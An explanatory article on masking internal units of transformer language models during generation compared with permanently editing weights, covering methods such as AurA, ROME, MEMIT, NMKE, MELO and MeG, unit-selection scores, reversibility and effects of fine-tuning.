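# Masking Units in a Language Model During Generation Instead of Editing Its Weights

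## What it means to mask a unit while a model is generating

A language model predicts text one piece at a time, and its behaviour depends on its weights, the millions or billions of numbers set during training. Developers usually change that behaviour by changing the weights, either by training the model further or by editing some of them directly. Masking leaves the stored weights unchanged. While the model runs, extra code multiplies the outputs of chosen internal components by numbers such as 0 or 0.25, and the model continues computing with the reduced values. An operator can therefore lift the mask for the next word, reply or user. Researchers have tried such masks to reduce toxic language, social bias and hazardous knowledge, and they also use them to find out what a component does.

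### How a transformer produces one token

Modern large language models are mostly transformers, a neural-network design from 2017. A transformer handles text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. It looks up a vector for each token, typically a list of a few thousand numbers, and passes that vector through a stack of layers. Each layer computes something from the vector and adds the result to it. The vector at any stage is called the hidden state. In *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024) describe this computation as a running sum, in which the final hidden state equals the starting vector plus everything the layers have added.

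A layer does two kinds of computation. Attention moves information between positions in the text, using several heads that run in parallel. Each head compares a query vector for the current token with a key vector for every token so far, turns the comparisons into proportions, and adds up a third set of vectors, called values, in those proportions. The feed-forward layer then works on each position separately. It multiplies the hidden state by a matrix, applies a simple nonlinear function to each resulting number, and multiplies by another matrix to return to a vector of the original length.

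After the last layer, one more matrix turns the hidden state into a score for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function converts these scores to probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. Adding the same amount to every score therefore leaves the probabilities unchanged, and only the differences between scores matter, as *Mechanistic Interpretability in the Presence of Architectural Obfuscation* (2025) points out. The program picks a token, appends it to the text and runs the model again.

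To generate a new token, the model needs the keys and values of all earlier tokens. These do not change once computed, so the model stores them in a KV cache instead of recomputing them at every step. It first processes the prompt in one parallel pass and caches the prompt's keys and values. Each later step processes only the newest token and adds its key and value to the cache, as *KV Cache Compression Through the Lens of Transform Coding* (2026) describes. The cache complicates masking a little, because its entries reflect whatever mask was on when the model computed them.

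### Kinds of unit

A unit is one internal component that a mask can act on, and its activation is the number it outputs for a given token.

The commonest choice is the feed-forward neuron, one of the numbers in the middle of the feed-forward layer. Each neuron has a fixed output vector, and the layer's output is the sum of those vectors, each multiplied by its neuron's activation. Many recent models use a variant with an extra matrix. All the models in *Concentrated Causal Influence, Distributed Diagnostic Information* (2026), Gemma-4-12B among them, compute

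W_down(σ(W_gate x) ⊙ W_up x)

where x is the layer's input, σ is the nonlinear function and ⊙ means multiplying entry by entry. The activation here is the whole product inside the outer brackets. Some work, including that paper when it selects neurons, records only the factor σ(W_gate x), so "the activation of a neuron" can mean different numbers in different places. (The "gate" in the matrix's name is unrelated to the gates that decide when a mask acts.)

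An attention head is a much larger unit than a neuron. Its output is a vector, which the mask multiplies by a single number. Mistral-7B, a model with seven billion weights, has about a thousand heads. LLaVA-1.5-7B, of similar size, has 32 feed-forward layers of 11,008 neurons each, or about 352,000 in total.

A mask can also act on one coordinate of the hidden state, the vector that runs through the layers. There is less reason to expect a single coordinate to mean anything. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, explain why with word vectors: one could apply an arbitrary linear transformation to them, undo it in the weights that follow, and have an identical model with different coordinates. A nonlinear function applied to each number separately breaks that symmetry, so they use the word "neuron" only where there is such a function. But Fereidouni, Sajjad and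 colleagues (2026), in *GAPS*, call hidden-state coordinates neurons, so a reader comparing results has to check which kind of unit each paper describes.

Even true neurons seldom have a single function. OpenAI's GPT-4 wrote short explanations for the roughly 307,000 neurons of the older model GPT-2, and according to a LessWrong post, *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*, the explanations captured more than half of the variance in activation for only 5,203 of them, under 2%. A leading explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more features of its input than it has neurons by giving each feature a direction nearly at right angles to the others. The features then interfere slightly, but most features are absent from most text, so the interference does little harm. Elhage and colleagues demonstrated this in very small networks trained on artificial data. With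 five features and two dimensions, a network whose features were all usually present represented only the two most important. When the features were rare, it represented more than two. That large language models work the same way is a hypothesis, though a well-supported one.

Masking a neuron because it promotes insults also removes whatever else it was contributing. In *Fairness Evaluation and Inference Level Mitigation in LLMs*, Nadeem, Dras and Naseem (2025) argue against removing neurons permanently, mainly because a neuron that amplifies bias in one conversation may carry facts or help the model keep track of the discussion in another.

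Sparse autoencoders are an attempt to find cleaner units. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that rewrites a hidden state h as a much longer list of numbers z, nearly all of them zero for any given token, and then rebuilds the hidden state from that list. *SAEScientist-Bench* (2026) gives the reconstruction as

ĥ = b_dec + Σ z_f d_f

where z_f is the activation of feature f, d_f is that feature's direction in the hidden state, and b_dec is a constant. The list is typically 10 to 100 times longer than the hidden state, by the account in *From Black Box to Controller* (2026), which mentions features in GPT-2 that respond only to email addresses or only to chemical formulas. Nothing guarantees that the features are statistically independent of each other. To mask feature f with multiplier g_f, one can add (g_f − 1) z_f d_f to the hidden state. This scales the feature and leaves alone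 whatever the autoencoder failed to reconstruct.

### The general form, with a small example

Write a for the activations of a feed-forward layer's neurons and g for the mask, a list with one multiplier per neuron. The masked layer outputs

W_down(g ⊙ a)

A multiplier g of 1 leaves a neuron unchanged, 0 silences it, and values in between dampen it. g can also exceed 1, which amplifies the neuron, or be negative, which inverts it. In *Head Pursuit*, Basile, Maiorca and colleagues (2025) multiplied chosen attention heads in Mistral-7B by −1. Inverting 32 chosen heads reduced the number of toxic outputs to 66% of the original count on one set of prompts and 49% on another, while inverting 32 random heads gave 113% and 95%.

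Clamping replaces an activation with a set value regardless of what it was, so it does not fit the formula. For example, clamping can make a neuron's activation nonzero when it was zero, which no multiplier can do.

Some methods scale the input to the nonlinear function instead of its output, which can change the result. With ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero, both approaches give the same result for any multiplier of zero or more. With SiLU, a smoother function, the results can differ. For an input of 2, halving the input gives 0.73, while halving the output gives 0.88.

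Suppose three neurons, A, B and C, have activations 2.0, 0.5 and 1.0 at the moment the model is choosing between an insulting word and a neutral one. Per unit of activation, they push the insulting word's score above the neutral word's by +1.5, −0.4 and +0.2. The gap between the scores is then

2.0 × 1.5 − 0.5 × 0.4 + 1.0 × 0.2 = 3.0

If these are the only two candidates, the insulting word has probability 1/(1 + e^−3.0), or 0.95.

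| Mask (A, B, C) | Gap | Probability of the insulting word |
|---|---|---|
| No mask (1, 1, 1) | 3.0 | 0.95 |
| A dampened to a quarter (0.25, 1, 1) | 0.75 | 0.68 |
| A silenced (0, 1, 1) | 0 | 0.50 |
| B silenced (1, 0, 1) | 3.2 | 0.96 |

Silencing A makes the insult and the neutral word equally likely. The neutral word does not become the likelier one, because nothing in this example favours it. Silencing B makes the insult slightly more likely, because B was suppressing it. As A is dampened, the insult's probability falls slowly at first. Dampening A to a quarter removes three quarters of its push towards the insult, but the insult is still the likelier word.

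The arithmetic in the example gives only the direct effect of masking the unit. In a real model, later layers take the altered hidden state as input, so their outputs change too, and those changes can strengthen or partly undo the direct effect. Measuring the total effect requires running the model.

### Masking an activation and masking a steering vector

A related technique adds a steering vector v to the hidden state h, giving h + αv, where α sets the strength. Researchers usually obtain v by comparing hidden states from examples of wanted and unwanted behaviour. Some recent methods mask this vector. Fereidouni and colleagues multiply each coordinate of v by 0 or 1 before adding the vector to h. SADI, an earlier method that *Don't Lose Focus* (2026) uses for comparison, keeps only the elements with the largest activation differences.

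A 0 in a mask on activations removes the unit's contribution, whereas a 0 in a mask on a steering vector leaves the model's own value at that coordinate unchanged. The effect of silencing a unit also depends on the input. In the example above, silencing A removes 3.0 from the gap when A's activation is 2.0 and nothing when it is zero. A steering vector adds the same amount in both cases, unless some further rule limits it. A result about one technique is therefore weak evidence about the other.

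### Fixed, switched and adaptive masks

The literature often runs together three arrangements that differ in what decides the multipliers.

A fixed mask uses the same multipliers for every input. One example is AurA, a method for reducing toxic language from *Whispering Experts* (Suau, Delobelle and colleagues, 2024). It scores each neuron by how well its activation separates toxic sentences from harmless ones, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, and sets the multiplier to twice the difference between 1 and the score. A neuron scoring 0.75 gets a multiplier of 0.5, and one at or below chance keeps its full activation. The multipliers vary only between neurons, though Suau and colleagues call this "dynamic". Because they don't change with the input, a developer can build such a mask into the weights and needs no runtime step.

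An operator can also keep a fixed mask outside the weights and switch it on and off. *SGM* (Wang, MaungMaung and Echizen, 2025) applies AurA's formula to models that take images as well as text. It describes the suppression as adaptive, though again the multipliers do not depend on the input. *SGM* also demonstrates that the mask is reversible. Wang and colleagues had LLaVA-1.5-7B describe a picture of a puppy shut in a cage. The description was full of profanity without the mask and used neutral phrases such as "difficult situation" with it. When they removed the mask, the model returned to its original behaviour.

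This is a single published example, but the outcome needs little further evidence because the weights never changed. The example is weaker evidence about lifting a mask partway through a conversation, which restores the computation only for later tokens. The text the model wrote under the mask remains in the conversation, and the cached keys and values from that stretch also remain unless the serving software recomputes them.

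An adaptive mask has multipliers that depend on the current input or on the conversation so far. It needs a gate, which is a rule that determines from the input whether, where or how strongly the mask acts. In the method of Nadeem and colleagues, the multiplier is a function of two scores that the system recomputes as the dialogue proceeds, one for bias in the current turn and one for how firmly biased ideas persist across turns. An adaptive mask is meant to leave ordinary inputs alone, which a fixed mask does only to the extent that its neurons are inactive on them. But a gate can fire when it should not or stay off when it should fire, and evidence that a fixed mask works does not show that a gate avoids these errors.

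### Where the idea came from

Researchers have long switched off parts of a network to see what breaks. *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?* (2019) multiplied each attention head's output by a variable set to 0 or 1 and called the operation masking. In 2021 Dai, Dong and colleagues, in *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, located about four feed-forward neurons per fact in BERT, a model that fills in blanks. Setting those neurons' activations to zero lowered the probability of the correct answer by 29% on average, and doubling them raised it by 31%. The same paper also tried changing the corresponding weights, so it is a predecessor of both runtime masking and weight editing.

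Another line of work started from "expert" neurons, whose activation shows whether a concept is present in the text. *Finding Experts in Transformer Models* (2020) forced the top experts for "bird" in a GPT-2 model, and the effect levelled off at about 200 units, or 0.048% of those examined. In *Self-conditioning Pre-Trained Language Models* (2021), Suau, Zappella and Apostoloff clamped such neurons to their typical values for a concept and found that as few as three could steer a model with 345 million weights. AurA later adapted the approach to suppress a concept instead of inducing one.

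*Inference-Time Intervention* (Li, Patel and colleagues, 2023) added a "truthful" direction to the outputs of selected attention heads at every token, which raised the truthfulness score of the model Alpaca from 32.5% to 65.1%. This method shifted the outputs rather than masking them, and it acted on every answer. Gated methods followed, and *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering* (Lee, Padhi and colleagues, 2024) added a steering vector for refusal only when the hidden state resembled that of a chosen category of prompt, such as hate speech. Newer methods are also more selective about which units they change. *Distributed Sparse Interventions in Language Models* (Ernst, Linhardt and colleagues, 2026) induced 12 different tasks in three models by intervening on fewer than 0.1% of neurons, spread over many layers.

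## Choosing between a runtime mask and a permanent weight edit

A developer can build a fixed mask into a model's weights without changing its architecture. If the mask's multipliers depend on the input, the developer must also add new parts to the network. The choice between masking and editing therefore matters most when the mask depends on the input or when the operator wants to be able to remove it.

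### When a mask is already a weight edit

In a masked feed-forward layer, the multipliers g act on the activations a just before the matrix W_down. Multiplying entry by entry has the same effect as multiplying by diag(g), a matrix with the entries of g on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Therefore

W_down(g ⊙ a) = (W_down diag(g)) a

If g is constant, the matrix in brackets on the right is constant too, so the developer can compute it once, store it in place of W_down and delete the masking code. Each column of W_down is one neuron's output vector, so a multiplier of 0.25 shrinks that column to a quarter of its length and a multiplier of 0 turns it into zeros. The edited model gives the same output as the masked one on every input, apart from rounding.

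Suau and colleagues recommend folding AurA's multipliers into the model's weights before serving it. AurA dampens a neuron's response before the nonlinear function, where the layer computes Wx + b, so they multiply the neuron's row of W and its entry in b by the neuron's multiplier. The model then runs as usual. A fixed mask on an attention head can be folded in similarly, by scaling the part of the attention output matrix that multiplies that head's output. No existing matrix can absorb the multiplier for an SAE feature, because the feature's activation is a nonlinear function of the hidden state. If the autoencoder computes each feature independently of the others, a fixed mask on one feature amounts to adding one new neuron to the model.

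A permanent weight edit can fail to reproduce the mask when g varies with the input. Neuron A in the earlier example had an activation of 2.0 and raised the insulting word's score by 3.0. If a gate dampens the neuron to a quarter in hostile conversations and leaves it alone in others, and its activation is 2.0 in both, it has to contribute 0.75 in hostile conversations and 3.0 in the others. A single stored weight w would have to satisfy both 2w = 0.75 and 2w = 3.0, which is impossible. The same problem arises for the whole matrix whenever two inputs produce the same activations but different multipliers.

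Editing the original W_down cannot reproduce a mask g that changes with the input, but adding weights can. A developer could train a small network to compute g and ship it as part of the model, which would then adapt to each input while its parameters stayed fixed. Many feed-forward layers already do something like this by multiplying W_up x by a factor σ(W_gate x) that depends on the input.

### Weight edits can be selective too

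A weight edit can affect some inputs differently from others, even though the stored numbers are the same for all of them. This counters a common argument for adaptive masks, that a weight edit acts on every input alike. The clearest example is ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), a method for changing a single fact, from *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* by Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022).

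ROME treats W_down, here written W, as a lookup table. The activations that enter the matrix are a key k, and the output Wk is the value stored under that key. (These keys and values have nothing to do with the ones in attention.) Suppose the aim is to make the model place the Space Needle in Paris. ROME first averages the activations at the last token of "Space Needle" over a set of short texts, which gives the key k\*. It then searches for a value v\* that makes the model predict "Paris". Finally it replaces W with

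Ŵ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ, where Λ = (v\* − Wk\*) / ((C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk\*)

The matrix C records how keys vary across a sample of Wikipedia text. The update has rank one, so all its rows are multiples of a single vector. *Rewriting a Deep Generative Model* (2020), an earlier paper that derived the rule, points out that this vector depends only on the overall key statistics and the targeted key. The new value affects only how far each row moves.

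Multiplying the edited matrix by an arbitrary key k gives

Ŵk = Wk + s(k)(v\* − Wk\*), where s(k) = (k\*ᵀC⁻¹k) / (k\*ᵀC⁻¹k\*)

Every input gets the same correction, v\* − Wk\*, scaled by a number s(k) that depends on the input and acts as a soft gate inside the weights. s(k) is 1 for the edited key and close to 0 for keys that have little in common with it, so the layer's output hardly changes for those keys.

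The matrix C weakens the edit's response to features that most text shares. Suppose keys have two uncorrelated coordinates, with mean squares of 4 and 1 across ordinary text, and let k\* be (1, 1). An input with key (1, 0) matches k\* only on the first, more common coordinate and gets s = 0.2, while an input with key (0, 1) matches only on the rarer one and gets s = 0.8.

Meng and colleagues measured selectivity on CounterFact, a dataset of false statements to insert, each with prompts about similar subjects whose answers should stay the same. Before any edit, GPT-2 XL gave a higher probability to the original answer than to the false one on 78.1% of these neighbouring prompts. This fell to 75.4% after a ROME edit and to 40.4% after ordinary fine-tuning of one layer on the same statement. The ROME edit also made the false answer more probable than the original on 96.4% of paraphrased prompts,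 so its selectivity wasn't just the result of a weak edit. In this test, the common argument fits plain fine-tuning fairly well but fits ROME badly.

However, the selectivity depends on the quality of the keys. *Keys to Robust Edits* (Yan, Wang and colleagues, 2024) examines k\*ᵀC⁻¹k, which it calls whitened similarity, in LLaMA-2. Rephrasing the subject usually cut the normalised similarity from 1 to below 0.4. An edit that moves Slovenia to Antarctica can therefore fail when the prompt uses "Republic of Slovenia". ROME's success rate fell from 100% to 61% on rephrased subjects, and to about 90% when the prompt included a long unrelated passage.

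These failures are misses, in the sense used for gates. Yan and colleagues also looked for false alarms by searching about 80 million tokens of text for keys close to those of edited subjects. They found that a passage ending in "Kobe" had a key much like Michael Jordan's. But they were looking for the closest matches, and they reported how similar the keys were without counting changed answers. In their main test, ROME left 96.1% of related facts intact, so false alarms look much rarer than misses.

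The remedy was to add an explicit gate, a small trained module in front of the edited matrix that determines, for each token, whether to move the current key towards k\*. On rephrasings absent from the module's training data, ROME's success rose from 62.6% to 75.5%, while the share of related facts left intact fell to 94.6%. The edited model now has a runtime component with a threshold to tune, which makes it similar to an adaptive mask.

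An adaptive mask separates the condition for applying a change from the change itself. In ROME, k\* and C determine s(k), so an operator who finds the edit firing on the wrong inputs has no threshold to raise, and an input that is half similar gets half the correction. With a separate gate, the operator can log the score for each input, move the threshold without changing the multipliers, or turn the mask off. The gate can also use information that may be missing from the layer's current input, such as an account setting or a score from earlier in the conversation. These options don't guarantee that the gate is more accurate than ROME's built-in one, so accuracy has to be measured case by case.

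ROME writes a new answer into the model's weights, whereas a mask can only scale what the units already contribute. Masking is often enough to suppress a behaviour, but it is a poor way to correct an outdated fact.

### Undoing a change and finding out what it was

To undo a runtime mask, the operator sets the multipliers back to 1. A weight edit is also easy to undo if the developer kept the original weights. For a single ROME edit, the developer can instead keep just the two vectors that make up the update and subtract their product. Removing one edit from a long series is harder because ROME computes each update from the current weights, so removing an early edit leaves later ones slightly wrong wherever the keys overlap. Folding a mask into the weights can also destroy information, since a developer without the original weights can use division to restore a column multiplied by 0.25 but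 can't restore one multiplied by 0.

An edit can often be reversed even without the original weights. *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* (Youssef, Zhao et al., 2025) split the edited matrix into a sum of rank-one pieces ordered by size and dropped the largest few, on the reasoning that an edit has to be prominent in the matrix to work. The number dropped ranged from 1 to 15. With the best number for each model, the next token matched the unedited model's for 94% of single ROME edits in GPT-2 XL, 80% in GPT-J and Llama 3, and 63% in Qwen2.5. Removing the edit was easier than recovering the original answer.

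Edits also leave traces that an auditor can detect. With the original weights, an auditor can subtract them from the edited ones and see which matrices changed. Youssef and colleagues worked without the originals. They trained part of a model on 600 edited matrices to output the object that each edit had inserted. On new edits, it named the right object 89% to almost 100% of the time, depending on the model and the editing method. If an edit placed the Space Needle in Paris, this method would reveal "Paris" but not the Space Needle, which would still narrow the search considerably.

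A runtime mask is simpler to document than a weight edit because the whole intervention is a list of units, their multipliers and a gate whose decisions the operator can log. But the mask is stored outside the weights, so an auditor needs access to the serving system to find it.

### What stays in the model

Reversal would be hard to explain if editing overwrote the original fact. Holmov, Youssef and colleagues (2026), in *One Mask to Rule Them All*, provide evidence that it mostly does not. They studied ROME and MEMIT, a successor that can insert many facts at once across several layers. For each combination of method and model they trained a single mask of zeros and ones over the edited weights, and tested it on edits to other facts. With ROME they used 3,000 edits for training and 1,700 for testing, and with MEMIT 1,000 for each. (This mask multiplies weights, so it is not a runtime mask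 on activations.)

The masks removed between 4.5% and 15.3% of the weights in one edited layer. With the masks, the models ranked the original answer above the inserted one for 68% to 82% of the unseen edits, compared with at most 7% without them. On a stricter measure, the masked models' top prediction matched the unedited model's for 60% to 78% of the edits. The masks were trained on other facts, so they are unlikely to have supplied the original answers themselves.

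Holmov and colleagues attribute the result to attention. The edited layer adds an unusually strong signal to the hidden state, and attention in later layers picks up that signal instead of the original fact. Later feed-forward layers behave much as before. When the researchers kept the mask on during editing, ROME's success rate dropped from 98% to 38%, which suggests the edits depend on this mechanism. This is good evidence that ROME and MEMIT suppress facts rather than erase them. The evidence does not cover editing methods that work differently, such as training a second network to propose weight changes.

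A runtime mask doesn't change the weights, so the knowledge stays in the model. Inactive masked units are not evidence that the information is gone. In *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) warn against treating an inactive SAE feature as evidence that a concept is absent, because the concept can be split over several features or absorbed by a more specialised one.

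The choice between a mask and an edit matters when someone asks for information to be deleted. A mask can make a model less likely to output a person's address while the mask is on, but anyone who holds the weights can run the model without it. A ROME or MEMIT edit is somewhat harder to get around, but the original fact may still be recoverable. The technical evidence does not support calling either method deletion. Whether suppression is enough to meet a particular legal duty is a separate question. Gradient-based unlearning at least aims to remove the information, by training the model to lose it.

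### Making many changes over time

Applying weight edits one after another can damage a model. In *Edit Less, Achieve More*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2025) made 2,000 successive edits to LLaMA3-8B-Instruct, using question-and-answer facts from the zsRE dataset. They compared their own method, NMKE (Neuron-Specific Masked Knowledge Editing), with others, including AlphaEdit, which confines each update to directions that existing knowledge barely uses, and WISE, which keeps the edits in a separate memory and routes inputs to it. The table gives the share of edits that worked after a given number of edits.

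| Method | After 10 | After 100 | After 1,000 | After 2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | 0.96 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| MEMIT | 0.98 | 0.06 | 0.04 | 0.03 |
| AlphaEdit | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.93 | 0.32 |
| WISE | 0.83 | 0.71 | 0.41 | 0.37 |
| NMKE | 0.93 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.94 |

The damage extended beyond the edited facts. After 1,500 edits with AlphaEdit, the model scored zero on tests of school mathematics and programming. Liu and colleagues attribute this to updates that alter whole layers and so disturb neurons unrelated to the edited fact.

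NMKE restricts each update to selected neurons. For every batch of edits, it scores each neuron by how much amplifying the neuron's contribution raises the log probability of the target token. It keeps neurons that help across many prompts and neurons that matter strongly for at least one. The spread of the scores determines how many of each kind it keeps. A binary mask then cancels the weight update for all other neurons.

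The mask that the paper calls "dynamic" changes between batches of edits and determines which weights the developer alters. The term could be confusing, because the weights are fixed after editing and no mask operates during generation. NMKE's results are therefore evidence about weight editing and only weak evidence about runtime masks. The method also does not fully protect unrelated facts. On CounterFact, its score for leaving them unchanged fell from 0.86 after 10 edits to 0.38 after 2,000.

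Some of the damage from weight edits comes from applying them one after another. When Holmov and colleagues used MEMIT to insert 1,000 facts into GPT-2 XL at once, perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, rose only from 17.8 to 17.9. In LLaMA-3.2 it rose from 9.5 to 10.8. A developer who can wait may therefore do better to collect corrections and apply them together to a copy of the original weights.

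Runtime masks don't build up damage in the weights, but a fixed mask that grows to serve many purposes silences more and more units, and silencing even a few badly chosen ones can break a model. Liu and colleagues silenced ten neurons that LLaMA2-7B uses across many subjects, and its accuracy on college biology questions fell from 37.5% to 4.2%, with much of the output turning into brackets and stray symbols. Silencing ten neurons specific to the task lowered accuracy by about two percentage points.

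With many separate adaptive masks, false alarms add up instead. If 100 gates each fire wrongly on 0.1% of ordinary inputs, independently of one another, about 9.5% of those inputs will trigger at least one. WISE's decline in the table shows that keeping changes outside the original weights does not by itself make them scale.

### Fine-tuning, release and the serving software

An edited model runs in any software that could run the original, but a runtime mask needs software that can intercept activations and, if the mask is adaptive, compute the gate. Upgrading or switching the serving software can silently drop the mask, and the model will still produce fluent text without it. An operator who relies on a mask therefore needs to check regularly that it is active.

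Further training is a risk to both masks and weight edits. *Can Fine-Tuning Erase Edits?* (Cheng, Youssef and colleagues, 2025) edited facts into several models and then fine-tuned them on unrelated material, mainly commonsense reasoning questions, in 254 configurations. Most configurations lost edits, but the amount lost varied widely. With 1,000 AlphaEdit edits in Llama 2, the success rate fell from 93% to 50% after fine-tuning with LoRA, which trains small add-on matrices and leaves the main weights frozen. With 1,000 MEMIT edits in GPT-J, full fine-tuning made almost no difference (99.1% before and 98.7% after).

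Fine-tuning only the unedited layers removed more edits than fine-tuning all layers. This is surprising if an edit is stored entirely in the edited matrix. It fits better with Holmov and colleagues' finding that edits work through attention in later layers, although neither paper tests the connection directly.

A runtime mask is a separate file, so fine-tuning can't delete it, but fine-tuning can change what the masked units do. The old mask may then suppress too little or suppress something else. Whether developers use a mask or a weight edit, they should expect to retest it after any further training and may have to redo it.

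The two differ more when the weights are released, because anyone who downloads them gets the edits and any mask folded into them, but gets a runtime mask only by choosing to install it. A weight edit is still weak protection against someone determined to reverse it, because Youssef and colleagues often recovered the original answers without any information about the edit.

### Loading weight changes for each input

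Some systems combine the two approaches. They store changes as small sets of weights and use a gate to select which set, if any, to apply to the current input.

*MELO* (Yu, Chen and colleagues, 2023) trains a separate block of LoRA weights for each batch of edits. It also stores a hidden state for each edited example in a database, where similar examples form clusters. For each input, MELO finds the cluster nearest to the input's hidden state at a chosen layer. If the hidden state falls within that cluster's radius, MELO adds the corresponding block to the original weights. Otherwise it adds zeros, and the model runs exactly as it did before the edits.

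The radius works like a gate's threshold. A larger radius covers more rephrasings, but it also makes clusters with different answers overlap. When this happens, MELO shrinks the older cluster, which loses any edits that then fall outside it. On zsRE with T5-Small, a model of 60 million weights, MELO scored 0.98 on the edited questions and 0.97 on rephrasings of them. A thousand edits needed about 120,000 extra weights. Yu and colleagues tested nothing larger than GPT-2 XL, so we can infer little from these figures about how well the clusters would separate in a modern chat model with long conversations.

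*Massive Editing for Large Language Models Based on Dynamic Weight Generation* (Wan, Lao and colleagues, 2025) describes MeG, a system that adds one neuron to a chosen feed-forward layer and generates that neuron's weights for each question instead of storing them. A diffusion model, the kind of network better known for generating images, takes 50 steps to produce the weights from an encoding of the question.

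For MeG's gate, Wan and colleagues assign each edited question a random label from 0 to 9 and train a small classifier to memorise the labels. The classifier's predictions have low entropy, a measure of uncertainty, for memorised questions and close paraphrases, and higher entropy for anything else. If the entropy is above a threshold, MeG sets the added neuron's weights to zero and the original model answers. With 1,024 to 10,000 edits on Phi-2 and GPT-J, MeG had a better combined score than the methods they compared it with, and the gap widened as the number of edits increased.

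MELO and MeG both leave the original weights intact, and unlike masks they can supply new answers. Like other gated methods, they return the old answer when the gate misses a relevant question and apply the wrong change when it fires by mistake. They differ in how easily an operator can withdraw a single fact. In MELO, deleting the fact's entry from the database should usually be enough, provided no neighbouring entry matches the same question. In MeG, the facts are spread through the diffusion model, so withdrawing one would probably mean retraining or adding another exception.

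### Which to use

The choice depends mostly on whether the change should apply to everyone, whether it has to supply a new answer, and who will hold the weights.

| Situation | Reasonable choice | Why, and what to check |
|---|---|---|
| Dampen the same units for every user and input | Fixed mask folded into the weights | Gives the same output as a runtime mask and needs no extra code; keep the original weights |
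| Try out a suppression that may be withdrawn | Fixed mask outside the weights, with a switch | Easy to compare on and off; check that it is active after every software update |
| Suppress a behaviour only for some users, topics or turns | Adaptive mask | The original matrices can't express the condition; measure misses and false alarms |
| Correct one outdated fact | Rank-one edit such as ROME | A mask can't supply the new answer; test rephrasings, similar subjects and general ability |
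| Make many corrections at once | Batch edit such as MEMIT, applied to the original weights | Avoids the damage from editing in sequence |
| Make corrections continually for months | NMKE, or weights loaded per input as in MELO | Repeated ROME or MEMIT edits fail within about 100; retest general ability regularly |
| Fine-tune the model later | Apply the edit or choose the mask after fine-tuning | Edits can fade, and masked units can change function |
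| Release the weights publicly | Not a runtime mask; an edit only where reversal would do little harm | Recipients can leave out a mask, and can often reverse an edit |
| Delete information from the model | Neither a mask nor a ROME or MEMIT edit | The original information can remain in the weights |

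## Choosing the units and how far to suppress them

To build a mask, a developer needs a list of units and a multiplier for each one. Developers usually collect examples of the unwanted behaviour, score every candidate unit on them, mask the units with the highest scores, and check that masking random units works less well. The common scores take little compute, but most of them measure how units respond to the behaviour, and the units that respond to it may not be the ones that produce it.

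### The selection procedure

The examples form two groups, which should differ in the behaviour and in as little else as possible. If the toxic sentences come from online arguments and the harmless ones from encyclopedia articles, units that respond to informal English will score highly. Pairing the examples reduces such differences. *CausalDetox* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to write a polite and a toxic paraphrase of each source sentence, so both versions cover the same topic. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) turned true statements into false ones by swapping a single fact for another of the same type.

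The developer then runs the model on every example and records the activations of all candidate units. A sentence has many tokens, so the developer reduces each unit's activations to one number per example, such as the maximum over the sentence or the value at the last token. Each unit's score summarises how that number differs between the two groups. Such scores need only one run per example, however many units there are.

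Next, the developer keeps the top k units, or all units above a threshold, and masks them together. It is best to choose k on examples held out from both the scoring and the final test.

The last step is to compare the selected units with random ones. Masking enough units of any kind changes the output, so a fall in toxicity alone does not show that the selection worked. When Suau and colleagues dampened random sets of neurons in MPT-7B, perplexity rose and toxicity barely changed. Ideally, the random units match the selected ones in number, layer and typical activation. Many units are nearly inactive on any given token, so masking an unmatched sample may have too little effect for a fair comparison.

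### Three scores

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures how well a unit's activation separates the two groups. It equals the probability that the unit's value z is higher on a random target example than on a random ordinary one, with ties counting half:

AUROC = P(z⁺ > z⁻) + ½ P(z⁺ = z⁻)

If a neuron's values are 3, 2 and 1 on three toxic sentences and 2.5 and 0.5 on two harmless ones, the toxic value is higher in four of the six pairs, so the AUROC is 0.67. The score does not depend on the unit's scale or on how many examples of each kind there are. But it can be low for specialised units that matter. Suppose a neuron fires strongly on one slur, which appears in a tenth of the toxic sentences, and otherwise behaves the same on both groups. Its AUROC is only 0.55, even if the neuron is the main reason the model uses that slur.

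Integrated gradients estimates how much each unit contributes to a chosen output F, such as the probability of an insulting word. It moves the activations in a straight line from a baseline a′, often zero, to their actual values a, and adds up the gradient along the way:

IG_i = (a_i − a′_i) ∫₀¹ ∂F(a′ + t(a − a′))/∂a_i dt

The scores of all the units add up to F(a) − F(a′). The earlier example with neurons A, B and C shows why the integral helps. The insulting word had a probability of 0.95, which is so close to 1 that small changes in A hardly affect it. Multiplying the gradient at that point by A's activation gives A a score of only 0.14. Integrated gradients gives it 0.45, which in this example equals the drop in probability when A is silenced. Dai and colleagues located their fact neurons with a version of this score.

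Integrated gradients is closer to a causal measure than AUROC because it uses how the model computes its output. However, the developer has to specify that output, and a score for one insult can miss neurons that promote other insults. The result also depends on the baseline, and the straight line from the baseline to the actual activations may pass through combinations of activations that the model never produces.

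The activation difference is the simplest of the three. For unit j and N pairs of examples, it is

D_j = (1/N) Σ_i (a_ij⁺ − a_ij⁻)

This score favours units with large activations. A unit that differs by 5 between the groups but normally varies by 50 ranks above one that differs by 0.5 and normally varies by 0.1, although the second separates the groups far better. Dividing D_j by the unit's standard deviation corrects this. The score also misses units that matter earlier in the sentence if the developer records activations only at the last token. Some work on withholding hazardous knowledge instead chooses SAE features by a score based on Fisher information.

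### A unit can detect a behaviour without causing it

A neuron might respond to an insult in the user's message and help the model answer politely. It would get a high AUROC for toxicity, but silencing it would make the model ruder. Another neuron might respond to the insult without affecting the next word.

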